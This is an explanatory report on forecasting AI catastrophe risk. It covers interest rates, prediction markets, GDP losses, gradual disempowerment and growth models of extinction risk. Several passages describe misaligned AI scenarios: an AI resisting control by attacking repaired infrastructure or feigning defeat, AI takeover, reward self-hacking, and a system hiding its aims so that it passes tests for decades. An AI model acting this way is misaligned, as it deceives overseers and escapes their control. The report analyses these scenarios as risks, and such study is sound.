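AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting a boom or a catastrophe, because technology companies borrow so much to build data centres. In March, Halperin thought this was probably already happening (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, agrees that data centres push rates up but finds that weaker housing investment has offset the effect for now.

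In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tried to separate these causes. They studied the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had faded. This rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They estimated it daily from bond prices and added up the changes in three-day windows around important news. News about government budgets accounted for about 20% of the rise. Around releases of major AI models, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Christensen and Rudebusch call the overall rise a puzzle.

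Andrews and Farboodi had already found that AI news lowers rates. They examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated in the periods around 17 of the releases, when forecasters on the website Metaculus also moved their expected date for general AI closer.

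Under a simple version of the interest-rate rule, this means that good news about AI made investors less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in that chance adds up to 2.9 points. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start in 2022 with an annual chance of at least 2.9%. The ten-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of that year, which is too low to reflect such a belief as well as ordinary growth and impatience.

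Andrews and Farboodi find their own estimates surprisingly large and consider other mechanisms. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. This can happen if AI enriches shareholders while people who hold safe bonds worry about their wages and save more. If Maresca is right, even a boom that everyone expected might not raise rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge other exceptions. For example, if new products kept extra money as useful as before, growth would not raise rates, although a risk of extinction still would.

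Even without these complications, a forecaster who solves the rule for the hazard rate of extinction gets an answer that depends more on the choice of γ than on the bond market. Economists usually assume values of γ between 0.5 and 5 in this rule. With a real rate of 2.9%, impatience of 1% and the historical US growth trend of 1.9%, the hazard rate is about 1% a year, or 9% over a decade, if γ is 0.5. It is zero if γ is 1 and negative, which is impossible, if γ is 2.

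### Whose beliefs the price reflects

Fradkin doubted that enough investors hold extreme views about AI to affect interest rates. Halperin replied that prices reflect something like an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth and perhaps by their tolerance for risk. On that account, if people with 1% of all wealth believed there was a 10% annual chance of extinction and everyone else believed there was none, the real rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

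In most markets, a few well-informed traders can correct a price because they profit from other people's mistakes. Profiting from a correct forecast of extinction is much harder. Someone who expects humanity to die out in 2035 could borrow now and spend the money, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow. They could also bet that bond prices will fall, but they would win only if other investors became worried while there was still time to spend the winnings. A trader who correctly forecasts a boom would be alive to collect the profits. Low interest rates are therefore stronger evidence against an imminent boom than against imminent extinction.

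In the 2023 blog post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues wrote that long-term interest rates were low either because transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or because markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Anyone who accepts the second explanation has no reason to infer a probability from market prices.

Fradkin also thought that other signs would appear before rates moved, such as data centres and power plants taking up 5% or 10% of GDP. Halperin disagreed, because rates respond to expected growth and can rise before anyone builds anything. But he declined to turn rates into a probability, and uses them as a sanity check on the most extreme forecasts. He told the Mercatus Center that even 5% growth would be hard to identify from interest rates, but that an expectation of 30% growth would raise them enormously. The check also works against some claims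 about extinction. If investors generally believed there was a 70% chance of extinction within three years, three-year bonds would have to pay about 50% a year.

### Prediction markets and insurance

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. But a contract on human extinction should cost almost nothing, however likely traders think extinction is, because nobody would be alive to spend the dollar.

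Andrews and Farboodi give the general reason. The price of an asset depends on the probability of each possible future and the value of money in that future, and money has no value after extinction. The probability of extinction therefore affects interest rates but not the relative prices of two assets that pay on the same date.

For disasters that people survive, the price instead overstates the probability. If a disaster would halve everyone's consumption and γ is 1, a dollar would be worth twice as much afterwards. A contract on a disaster with a 2% probability would then sell for nearly 4 cents. After a takeover by AI systems, a contract would have value only if whoever was in charge still honoured it.

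Long deadlines can also leave prices too high. Suppose a contract on an AI disaster by 2050 costs 10 cents, and a trader is sure that this is too much. The trader can pay 90 cents for the opposite contract and receive $1 after 24 years if no disaster occurs, a return of about 0.4% a year. Ten-year US government bonds paid about 5.06% on 2 December 2026, according to *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026). Unless the market pays interest on their money, traders have little reason to correct the price.

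Forecasters have few such prices to use. Halperin complained that no long-horizon prediction market covered the arrival of advanced AI, and that Metaculus and Manifold lack the financial incentives of a real market. The best contract he knew of, on the exchange Kalshi, was a bet on whether AI would by 2030 pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a person.

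Insurance fails for extinction because neither the insurer nor the customer would survive. It would also fail for a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, since insurers would probably be bankrupt. Catastrophe bonds might work for smaller disasters. Investors in these bonds receive extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. One such bond might pay four percentage points more than a safe one and become worthless if a single AI event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Investors who accept those terms must think the annual probability is below about 4%, because they also want a reward for bearing the risk. The median LEAP expert gives such an event a 62% chance by the end of 2050, or 3.9% a year, so the bond's price would be a useful check on the panel's forecast.

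The bond would also need a precise test of whether AI caused the catastrophe, because investors who stood to lose their money would have a strong incentive to argue that it did not.

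## Estimating the economic loss

To turn the probability of a catastrophe into an expected loss, a forecaster needs to know how much output the catastrophe would destroy. GDP is a fair measure of the loss as long as people survive and stay in charge. If they lose control, GDP could rise while they become poorer, and if they die out, economists have no agreed way to calculate the loss.

### Major harm events

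The smallest disaster in the table of outcomes kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The White House projects US GDP of $32.5 trillion for 2026, so $100 billion is about 0.3% of a year's output, and 50 deaths would have no measurable effect on GDP.

Even a third of one per cent may be too high, because GDP measures output rather than wealth. If a cyberattack destroys $100 billion of equipment, the country is $100 billion poorer, but GDP falls only by what the equipment would have produced. The repairs count as production and could even raise GDP. Fraud lowers GDP less still, because it mostly moves money from victims to thieves. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Hardly any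 of that would show up in the national accounts.

Infrastructure failures are different because production stops. An outage that halted a tenth of the American economy would cost $100 billion in about 11 days. If the whole loss fell within one quarter, it would cut that quarter's annualised growth rate by almost five percentage points. The drop would be obvious, though growth would rebound by about as much once production resumed. If the loss were spread evenly over a year, it would take about 1.2 points off growth in the first quarter and almost nothing off the next three.

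An effect of 1.2 points is hard to distinguish from ordinary measurement error. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, largely because of new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). BEA also lowered its figure for growth in the last quarter of 2025, from 1.4% in the first estimate to 0.5% in the third, according to its *GDP Price Index* (2026). A forecaster can therefore leave a disaster near the $100 billion threshold out of a growth forecast without making it much less accurate. For the far larger disasters in the same category, evidence on past collapses is a better guide.

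### What past collapses did to output

Economists began collecting data on rare disasters to explain why shares had returned so much more than government bills. In rich countries in the twentieth century, the gap was about seven percentage points a year, which seemed too large a reward for the ordinary risk of owning shares. In 1988, Thomas Rietz proposed that investors also want a reward for the small chance of a collapse like the Great Depression. Many economists doubted that such collapses were frequent or deep enough, so *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006) counted them.

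Barro looked for falls of at least 15% in GDP per person in 35 countries over 100 years, and treated consecutive years of decline as one disaster. He found 60, so a country had a 1.7% chance of entering a disaster in any given year. The average fall was 29%. The table below groups the 60 disasters by period.

| Period | Disasters | Average fall in GDP per person | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
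| First World War | 13 | 25% | 35% (Austria, Finland) |
| Great Depression | 16 | 24% | 36% (Uruguay) |
| Spanish Civil War | 2 | 23% | 31% (Spain) |
| Second World War | 18 | 42% | 64% (Germany, Greece) |
| Depressions after 1945 | 11 | 20% | 30% (Peru) |

Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, used better data that went back further and lowered the threshold for a crisis to a 10% fall. They found 152 crises in GDP and 95 in consumer spending. The chance of entering a crisis was about 3.5% a year, the average fall was 21% to 22%, and the average crisis lasted three and a half years.

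They added consumer spending because GDP can be misleading in a war. British GDP rose during both world wars, mostly because the government was buying weapons, while consumer spending fell sharply. In the United States, GDP per person fell by 28% between 1944 and 1947 as the army shrank after the Second World War, but consumer spending did not fall. Barro left that case and four similar ones out of the 60.

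Countries often regain part of what they lose in a disaster. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) estimates that consumption falls by about 30% over six years in an average disaster and that roughly half of the fall is later reversed, leaving people about 15% poorer in the long run than they would otherwise have been.

A forecaster of world output has to adjust these figures, because they describe only the countries that had a disaster. In the Second World War, 17 of Barro's 35 countries did not have a fall of at least 15%. If output per person in those 17 had stayed the same, the average fall across all 35 would have been about 22%, compared with 42% for the other 18. But a global AI catastrophe might affect every country, and by definition it would kill more than a tenth of humanity. If GDP per person falls by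 42% and the population falls by 10%, total GDP falls by 48%.

#### Why history is a weak guide

The worst disasters are often missing from the data. Malaysia and Singapore have no GDP figures for much of the Second World War, so Barro and Ursúa excluded both countries to avoid making disasters look rarer than they were. Earlier researchers had filled such gaps with guesswork. In one widely used dataset, Mexico's GDP grew smoothly through the revolution and civil war of the 1910s. A catastrophe that destroyed statistical offices everywhere would leave an even larger gap.

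Disasters are so rare that Nakamura and colleagues had to assume the same frequency, size and persistence for every country and decade, which they call a strong assumption. It is even harder to defend for AI, because the systems that might cause a catastrophe did not exist when the data were collected and become more capable every year.

Depressions and plagues also differ from a misaligned AI system because they don't respond to efforts to stop them. A virus can't target the laboratories working on a vaccine. An AI system trying to stay in control might attack a power station again as soon as engineers had repaired it, or pretend to be beaten. Wars are a closer comparison, since enemies adapt. But human armies need soldiers and workers, and they usually stop fighting when the other side surrenders, whereas an AI system might have no use for a surrender.

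An AI system that depended on power plants and chip factories run by people might still avoid destroying them, because it would damage itself. This suggests that the danger to output is greatest once machines can maintain themselves. In either case, the riskiest assumption to borrow from history is that economies recover half the loss, because rebuilding requires the cause of the disaster to be gone.

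### How a catastrophe would reduce output

Instead of relying on historical averages, a forecaster can estimate the loss from its causes. Economists often approximate output with this formula:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is the number of workers, and A is the efficiency with which the economy combines them. Suppose a disaster kills 10% of workers and leaves everything else intact. GDP falls by about 7%, but GDP per survivor rises by about 4% because each survivor has more capital to work with. If the disaster also destroys 20% of the capital, total GDP falls by about 13% and GDP per survivor falls by about 4%.

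Under this formula, even enormous death and destruction explain only a small part of an economic collapse like those of the Second World War. The rest has to come from lower efficiency, and one cause would be failed infrastructure. A factory without electricity produces nothing, however many workers and machines it has. The formula represents this poorly because it assumes that more of one input can always make up for less of another.

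Disrupted trade would lower efficiency even in places that the disaster never reached. GDP per person fell by 29% in Argentina between 1912 and 1917 and by 30% in Uruguay between 1912 and 1915, though neither country was a battlefield. Both declines began before the First World War, so the war can't have caused all of the fall, but the loss of trade with Europe plausibly caused much of the rest. Supply chains are longer now. If failed networks and lost trade cut efficiency by a quarter, the total fall in GDP in the example grows from 13% to 35%. The quarter is an invented figure, yet it affects the result more than the deaths and ruined buildings combined.

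Precautions can be expensive too, as they were during the Covid-19 pandemic. To stop a misaligned system from spreading, governments might shut down data centres and disconnect payment networks. The cost would depend on how much work firms had handed to AI, so a forecaster who expects rapid adoption should also expect a shutdown to do more damage. Fear would then discourage investment. Nakamura and colleagues found that consumption growth becomes several times more volatile during disasters than in normal years, which gives firms and households reason to postpone spending.

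These methods support an initial fall in output of roughly 20% to 65%, with no firm upper limit. Anyone who uses a single number should say which cause accounts for most of the fall.

### Disempowerment during a boom

A takeover that killed few people might not lower GDP at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any sudden attack. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, which gives ordinary people influence even over institutions that would not otherwise serve them. As AI systems replace human labour and judgement, institutions need people less, and votes and consumer choices have less effect. Losing influence in one area can also speed up its loss in another. For example, people with less income have less influence over the laws that might restore that income.

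*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, notes that the share of GDP going to owners of capital might approach 100% if AI mostly replaces workers. It compares such a society to a country that lives off a natural resource, where the revenue may benefit only a small elite.

Output could grow very quickly in the meantime. *The Economics of p(doom)* models an economy in which human work stops limiting production once machines can do all of it. Output then grows with the stock of computers and robots, perhaps by 20% to 30% a year. The paper also cites the idea of a "production web", a network of companies that trade with one another without human involvement. An AI system whose goals did not include human consumption could put nearly all output into more machines.

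This would appear as a boom in GDP, which is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. A dollar spent on a robot that builds other robots counts as much as a dollar spent on food. Consumer spending now makes up more than two-thirds of the American economy, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026), so GDP and living standards usually move together, but they might not if that share collapsed.

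Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of the economy shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people also become worse off. In the invented example below, the economy grows 7.2% a year and so quadruples in 20 years.

| | Today | After 20 years, relative disempowerment | After 20 years, absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 400 | 400 |
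| Consumption by people | 68 | 136 | 40 |
| Everything else, mostly new machines | 32 | 264 | 360 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 5% | 5% |

If the population is constant, people are twice as rich in one future and about 40% poorer in the other. GDP and labour's share of income are the same in both, so only consumption by people distinguishes them.

#### Objections

One objection is that people could live well without working, as many pensioners do, because they would own or tax the machines. The arithmetic supports this view. If the economy grew a thousandfold, people who kept 0.1% of its output would have as much as the whole economy produces now.

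David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts in an interview with Wiblin that a machine economy might be hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, that keeping people alive would be cheap, and that property rights might survive. But he doubts that owners who neither produce anything nor make decisions could rely on those rights. He compares them to kings who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. People who own no shares would be in an even weaker position, since they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

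The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether law and politics would protect people who had no economic leverage, which growth models can't settle. A forecaster who thinks property rights would hold should expect relative disempowerment at worst, with consumption rising, while one who thinks they would fail should expect consumption to fall, perhaps after rising for years.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people would fight back long before they became powerless. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. A slide towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance, as in their accounts, would be unusual in history. Jedlička also expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause serious disruption, much as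 a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

If Jedlička is right, the smooth boom in the table is unlikely. Strikes, bans and political conflict could lower output years before any loss of control, and might also prevent that loss. The objection is strongest for the early stages, when a strike can still close a factory, and weaker once machines run and guard the factory. Jedlička also offers historical comparisons as illustrations, not as evidence of how often resistance succeeds. Forecasts should therefore include some paths in which disempowerment begins with a recession.

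A forecaster also has to decide whether gradual disempowerment counts as misaligned AI, since every system involved could be doing what its owner asked. Under the rule in the definitions section, such a future would not count. But GDP could look the same as in a future where a misaligned system took control and kept the factories running.

### Extinction and the limits of GDP

Forecasters usually set GDP to zero after human extinction. This is a convention, since no one could measure GDP then. GDP values production at market prices, and without people there would be no buyers, markets or statistical office. If production also stopped, the zero would be uncontroversial.

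GDP per person is harder to interpret, because output and population would both be zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. It could also rise enormously on the way to extinction. If machines kept producing as much as the United States does today while the world's population fell to 5,000, the threshold for extinction in the earlier table, GDP per person would be $6.5 billion. The Dallas Fed's chart shows output per person falling to zero, which would happen only if production collapsed faster than the population or machine output weren't counted.

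National accountants have no agreed rule for whether to count what AI systems produce after human extinction. Statisticians treat a new data centre as investment because a person, company or government owns it and expects to benefit from it. After extinction, an AI system might build data centres for its own aims. An accountant could value them at zero because no person benefits, at the cost of the energy and materials used, or at whatever another AI system would give in exchange for them. With either of the last two methods, GDP might keep growing for centuries.

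*The Economics of p(doom)* avoids the problem by separating output from human consumption. In its model, human welfare depends on what people consume and whether they are alive to consume it, so output that an AI system uses for its own purposes adds nothing. This is the most sensible basis for the convention of zero, but a forecaster who adopts it is measuring what production does for people rather than production itself, and should tell readers so.

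### What to report beside GDP

A forecast that includes these outcomes needs several measures, because GDP can look the same in the worst of them as it does in prosperity. The table below shows the probable effect on each measure.

| | Major harm event near the threshold | Global catastrophe | Disempowerment | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | At most about 0.3% lower for a year | Perhaps 20% to 65% lower at first | Could rise quickly | Zero by convention |
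| Human consumption per person | Little change | Falls, possibly by more than GDP | Could rise or fall | Undefined |
| Population | Little change | Falls sharply | Could stay the same | Fewer than 5,000 |
| Deaths | May be as few as 50, or none | More than 10% of people within five years | Possibly few | Almost everyone |
| Labour's share of income | Little change | Uncertain | Falls, perhaps to near zero | Undefined |

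Human consumption is the most useful addition, but a few owners of AI companies could raise the average while most people became poorer. Khaleej Times reports that richer households are already driving most of the growth in American consumer spending. A forecaster should therefore also give the median household's consumption.

Forecasts need a separate line for deaths because births can offset them in the population total. The world's population grows by roughly 70 million a year, so even if a disaster killed 50 million people, the population could still be larger at the end of the year than at the start.

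Labour's share is useful mainly as an early warning, because it could fall for years before consumption did, while people still had the votes and bargaining power to respond. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and ordinary capital. That would help show whether income is going to people who own buildings and machines or to activities that AI systems run themselves. Neither share measures control directly, because a government could keep or lose the ability to switch off its country's AI systems whether labour's share was high or low.

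## Building the risk into a growth model

The simplest way to add a catastrophe to a growth forecast is to multiply each year's baseline output by the probability of surviving to that year. If output would otherwise grow by 2% a year and the hazard rate of a total loss is 0.14% a year, mean output grows by about 1.86% a year. By the end of 2050, it is about 3.4% below the baseline.

This method uses the same hazard rate whether the economy grows by 2% a year or by 30%, so faster growth always looks beneficial. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner point out that a constant risk of extinction has the same effect as a higher discount rate, which measures how much less people value the future than the present. The alternative is a model in which growth changes the risk. Such models are harder to build, and economists who build them disagree about whether faster growth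 makes a catastrophe more likely.

### An economy that machines run

Growiec and Prettner start from the moment when machines can do every economically valuable task better than people. They divide the inputs to production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the information that guides them:

Y = F(X, S)

Output (Y) depends on hardware (X) and software (S), which includes human thinking. Production requires both, so whichever is scarcer limits output. While people still have to do some of the thinking, their number and skills limit output. Once digital software can replace human thinking entirely, more thinking requires only more computers, so output can grow as fast as the stock of machines.

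Growiec and Prettner use historical data to set growth without an AI takeover at 1.75% a year. They try rates from 5% to 40% for full automation, a range that includes the 20% to 30% a year at which computing power has grown. They assume that energy and other inputs do not run short.

Running companies, governing countries and commanding armies are also tasks. If people kept doing them, their slow decisions would hold back the whole economy, so Growiec and Prettner conclude that explosive growth requires an AI takeover. They expect competition to push firms and governments into handing over their decisions, and they expect the handover to be irreversible. This step links growth to danger, and it is the easiest to dispute, because people might set the goals and limits while machines make the daily decisions, with little loss of speed.

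The benchmark is an AI takeover that goes well. The AI's goal is human welfare, and it is corrigible, meaning its goals can change as people learn more about what is good for them. It divides each year's output between consumption and new machines to maximize people's welfare over time. The risk of extinction from AI is zero, and people get all the benefits of 30% growth.

Growiec and Prettner then describe five ways in which a takeover could go badly for people. The AI may not care about people and may use all energy and materials for something else, in which case people die at once. Its idea of human welfare may be too narrow, so that it stops providing something it doesn't value, such as fresh water or breathable air. Or its idea may be too broad and include something lethal, such as a new drug that brings bliss, or bacteria that turn plant matter into energy but kill people.

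An AI with good goals could also fail later. Rapid growth may have side effects that build up, such as pollution, a greater danger of nuclear war or people's loss of purpose. If the AI's goals became fixed before anyone understood these effects, it would do nothing about them. Finally, the AI might stop working, perhaps because it had found a way to reward itself without doing anything. People would then depend on machines they could neither operate nor repair.

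In several of these cases, decades could pass between the takeover and the disaster. A forecast ending in 2050 might then include the boom but miss the extinction that followed.

### A hazard that rises with consumption

To describe side effects that build up, Growiec and Prettner need a hazard rate that changes over time. They begin with a formula from a 2020 model by Aschenbrenner:

m(t) = m̃ · C(t)^ε · H(t)^−β

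Here m(t) is the hazard rate at time t, C(t) is consumption and H(t) is the quantity of safety goods, meaning anything people produce to reduce the risk. The constant m̃ sets the general level of danger. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard rate by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety goods lowers it by about β%.

Suppose m̃ is 0.1% a year, ε is 1, β is 0.5, and consumption and safety goods both start at 1. The hazard is then 0.1% a year. If consumption doubles and safety goods stay the same, the hazard rises to 0.2%. If safety goods double too, the hazard is 0.14%, and safety goods would have to quadruple to bring it back to 0.1%. If β were 1.5, doubling both would cut the hazard to 0.07%. An economy that expands consumption and safety goods at the same rate therefore becomes more dangerous if ε is larger than β, and safer if ε is smaller. Aschenbrenner found that if this effect of scale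 is large and the returns to research diminish rapidly, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

An AI whose goals were fixed too early would produce no safety goods, so Growiec and Prettner drop the last term for that case. The hazard then keeps rising with consumption, and extinction is certain to happen eventually. Their calculations use two milder formulas. In one, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth adds the same amount to it every year. In the other, it rises towards a ceiling. The invented example below compares all three formulas, with consumption starting at 1 and growing by 30% a year.

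| What the hazard depends on | At takeover | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption (0.1% × C) | 0.1% | 1.4% | 19% | Extinction practically certain |
| Logarithm of consumption (0.1% × ln C) | 0% | 0.26% | 0.52% | 1.3% |
| Consumption, with a ceiling of 0.1% | 0% | 0.00006% | 0.0009% | 0.1% |

After 20 years, the highest hazard in the table is about 20,000 times the lowest, and nobody has data to choose between them.

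### What the model's planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner ask how high a probability of extinction an ideal planner, who cares only about human welfare, would accept in return for the boom. They do not try to predict the actual probability. The table shows their results for a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% after a takeover.

| Risk aversion (γ) | If extinction is certain, the earliest acceptable date | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Highest acceptable ceiling on the yearly hazard |
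|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years after takeover | Anything short of certainty | 8.9% |
| 1 | 42 years | 45% | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% | 0.00004% |

They consider 1.5 the realistic value of γ. One passage of the paper misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%. If the AI starts out aligned but would cause extinction after 50 years unless someone could correct it, the planner accepts about a 1.2% chance that nobody can correct it. If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts the AI.

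Most of these results follow from γ. When γ is above 1, no amount of wealth can raise welfare past a fixed limit, so a boom adds little and extinction takes away nearly everything. At a γ of 1.5, raising post-takeover growth from 5% to 40% increases the acceptable chance of immediate extinction only from 0.11% to 0.30%. When γ is 0.7, the boom is infinitely valuable and the planner will take almost any gamble. The "never" result comes from combining a high γ with a hazard that has no ceiling. If the hazard has a ceiling, the same planner accepts a small risk.

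The results also depend on a less visible assumption about how far above subsistence people start, because the model sets welfare to zero at subsistence. Working backwards from the paper's formulas and figures gives a starting point of about 47,000 times subsistence, which means that someone who spends $47,000 a year could subsist on $1 a year. If γ is 1.5, people that far above subsistence already have more than 99% of the welfare that unlimited wealth could give them, so they have almost nothing to gain from a boom.

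If people start at 100 times subsistence instead, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction under the same formulas rises from 0.28% to about 6%. That is above the 5% median that AI researchers gave in 2023 for extinction or permanent disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner call their results robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, but their tables vary γ, the growth rate and the discount rate, and not the starting point.

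### The time of perils

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster growth can make humanity's survival more likely, even if new technologies are dangerous. They study technology in general, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases as well as AI. They start from an idea Carl Sagan made famous, that humanity is living through a "time of perils". It has become powerful enough to destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

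In the simplest version of the model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose humanity has to pass through a range of technology levels where the hazard is 0.5% a year. The chance of surviving is 61% if this takes 100 years, and 78% if progress is twice as fast and it takes 50. Stopping progress halfway would be the worst choice, because the hazard would continue forever.

This argument works only if the danger eventually fades. To explain why it might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety:

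δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

δ is the hazard rate, δ̄ is a constant, A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. They give up the rest, either by paying for safety measures or by banning risky products. The exponent α measures how fast technology raises the danger, and β measures how fast sacrifices reduce it.

At first people are poor and value every bit of consumption, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, faster growth increases the danger each year but shortens the dangerous period.

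In this model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if β is greater than α and γ is greater than 1. The first condition means people can reduce the danger without becoming poorer as technology advances. The second means they care enough about safety as they get richer. In a simulation with growth of 2% a year and a hazard of 0.1% today, the hazard starts to fall in about 25 years and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

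#### When faster growth raises the risk

Developing a technology can also be dangerous. For example, an experiment might go wrong the first time someone tries it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and they use "state risk" for the danger of living with existing technology. If yearly transition risk rises in proportion to the pace of progress, speed doesn't change the total risk, because doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years. Charles Jones's model of AI risk assumes this proportional relationship. Faster progress lowers the total risk if yearly risk rises less than proportionally, and raises it if yearly risk rises more than proportionally.

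The invented example below combines state risk and transition risk. At today's pace, humanity would take 50 years to pass through a dangerous stage of technological development. State risk is 0.2% a year. Transition risk is 0.05% a year at today's pace and rises with the square of the pace.

| Pace of progress | Years needed | State risk, added up | Transition risk, added up | Chance of catastrophe |
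|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 100 | 20% | 1.25% | 19% |
| Today's | 50 | 10% | 2.5% | 12% |
| Twice today's | 25 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Ten times today's | 5 | 1% | 25% | 23% |

The last column is lower than the sum of the two before it because a catastrophe can happen only once. In this example, the safest pace is twice today's. Ten times today's pace, roughly the jump from 2% growth to 20%, is more dangerous than halving today's pace. Someone can therefore accept the argument for somewhat faster growth and still reject it for an AI-driven explosion in growth.

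The newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), similarly finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, according to a page of that version reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

Acceleration is safer when a planner responds well to the risk. In the 2024 model, once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as the exponent on the pace of progress is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). This limit is 5 with the values used in the simulation, compared with 1 when there is no planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing waste water for new diseases. Equipment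 that every laboratory must buy separately would help less.

Faster growth can also raise the risk if safety does not speed up with it. In one of their examples, technology becomes steadily more dangerous while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. There is some chance of survival if technology advances slowly, but none if it advances fast enough. Alignment research might follow such a timetable if it depends on people's time and on experience with each generation of systems.

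#### Who does the planning

Critics have mostly attacked the link between wealth and safety. According to a *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, he objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model attributes the danger to consumption, when technology is the more plausible source of the worst risks. The 2024 version adds technology to the hazard formula, which its authors think answers his objection. A commenter in an online discussion of the 2020 paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, relays an objection from Carl Shulman that is harder to fix. He pointed out that the model treats safety policy as if humanity made a single decision that was best for everyone.

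Real AI developers compete with each other. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the danger depends partly on market structure and on the institutions that shape the choice between speed and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. A misaligned AI could cause such a failure, because after a takeover people could no longer choose how much to spend on safety. The fall in risk that the model predicts as the world gets richer would then come too late.

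### When it pays to wait

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives a reason to adopt AI slowly. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have harmful uses, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to go back. For example, schools that rely on chatbots might be unable to drop them even after it became clear that students were learning less.

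Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is harmful, but each year without a disaster lowers the probability that it is. In one example, the initial probability is 20%, and a harmful technology takes an average of 20 years to cause a disaster. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. Waiting lets society collect this information before it commits to the technology. The best plan is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and to speed up adoption later.

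Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year, that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and that half of the sectors could not switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

The better technology has a slower timetable for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when someone misuses it. And if it will keep growing quickly for a very long time, a delay of a few years is a small loss compared with losing the future. When the damage is smaller than the benefit of the new technology, the result reverses, and faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

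Companies in this model would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. This could be corrected by a tax on using the technology or by a temporary ban in the sectors where the damage would be greatest.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how little it uses the technology. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* takes the opposite view and argues that, instead of pausing, people should run more small experiments to discover harms while they can still limit them. Misaligned AI is a problem for both arguments because a system that hides its aims could behave well for 20 years, or in every small experiment, so an absence of disasters would be much weaker evidence of safety.

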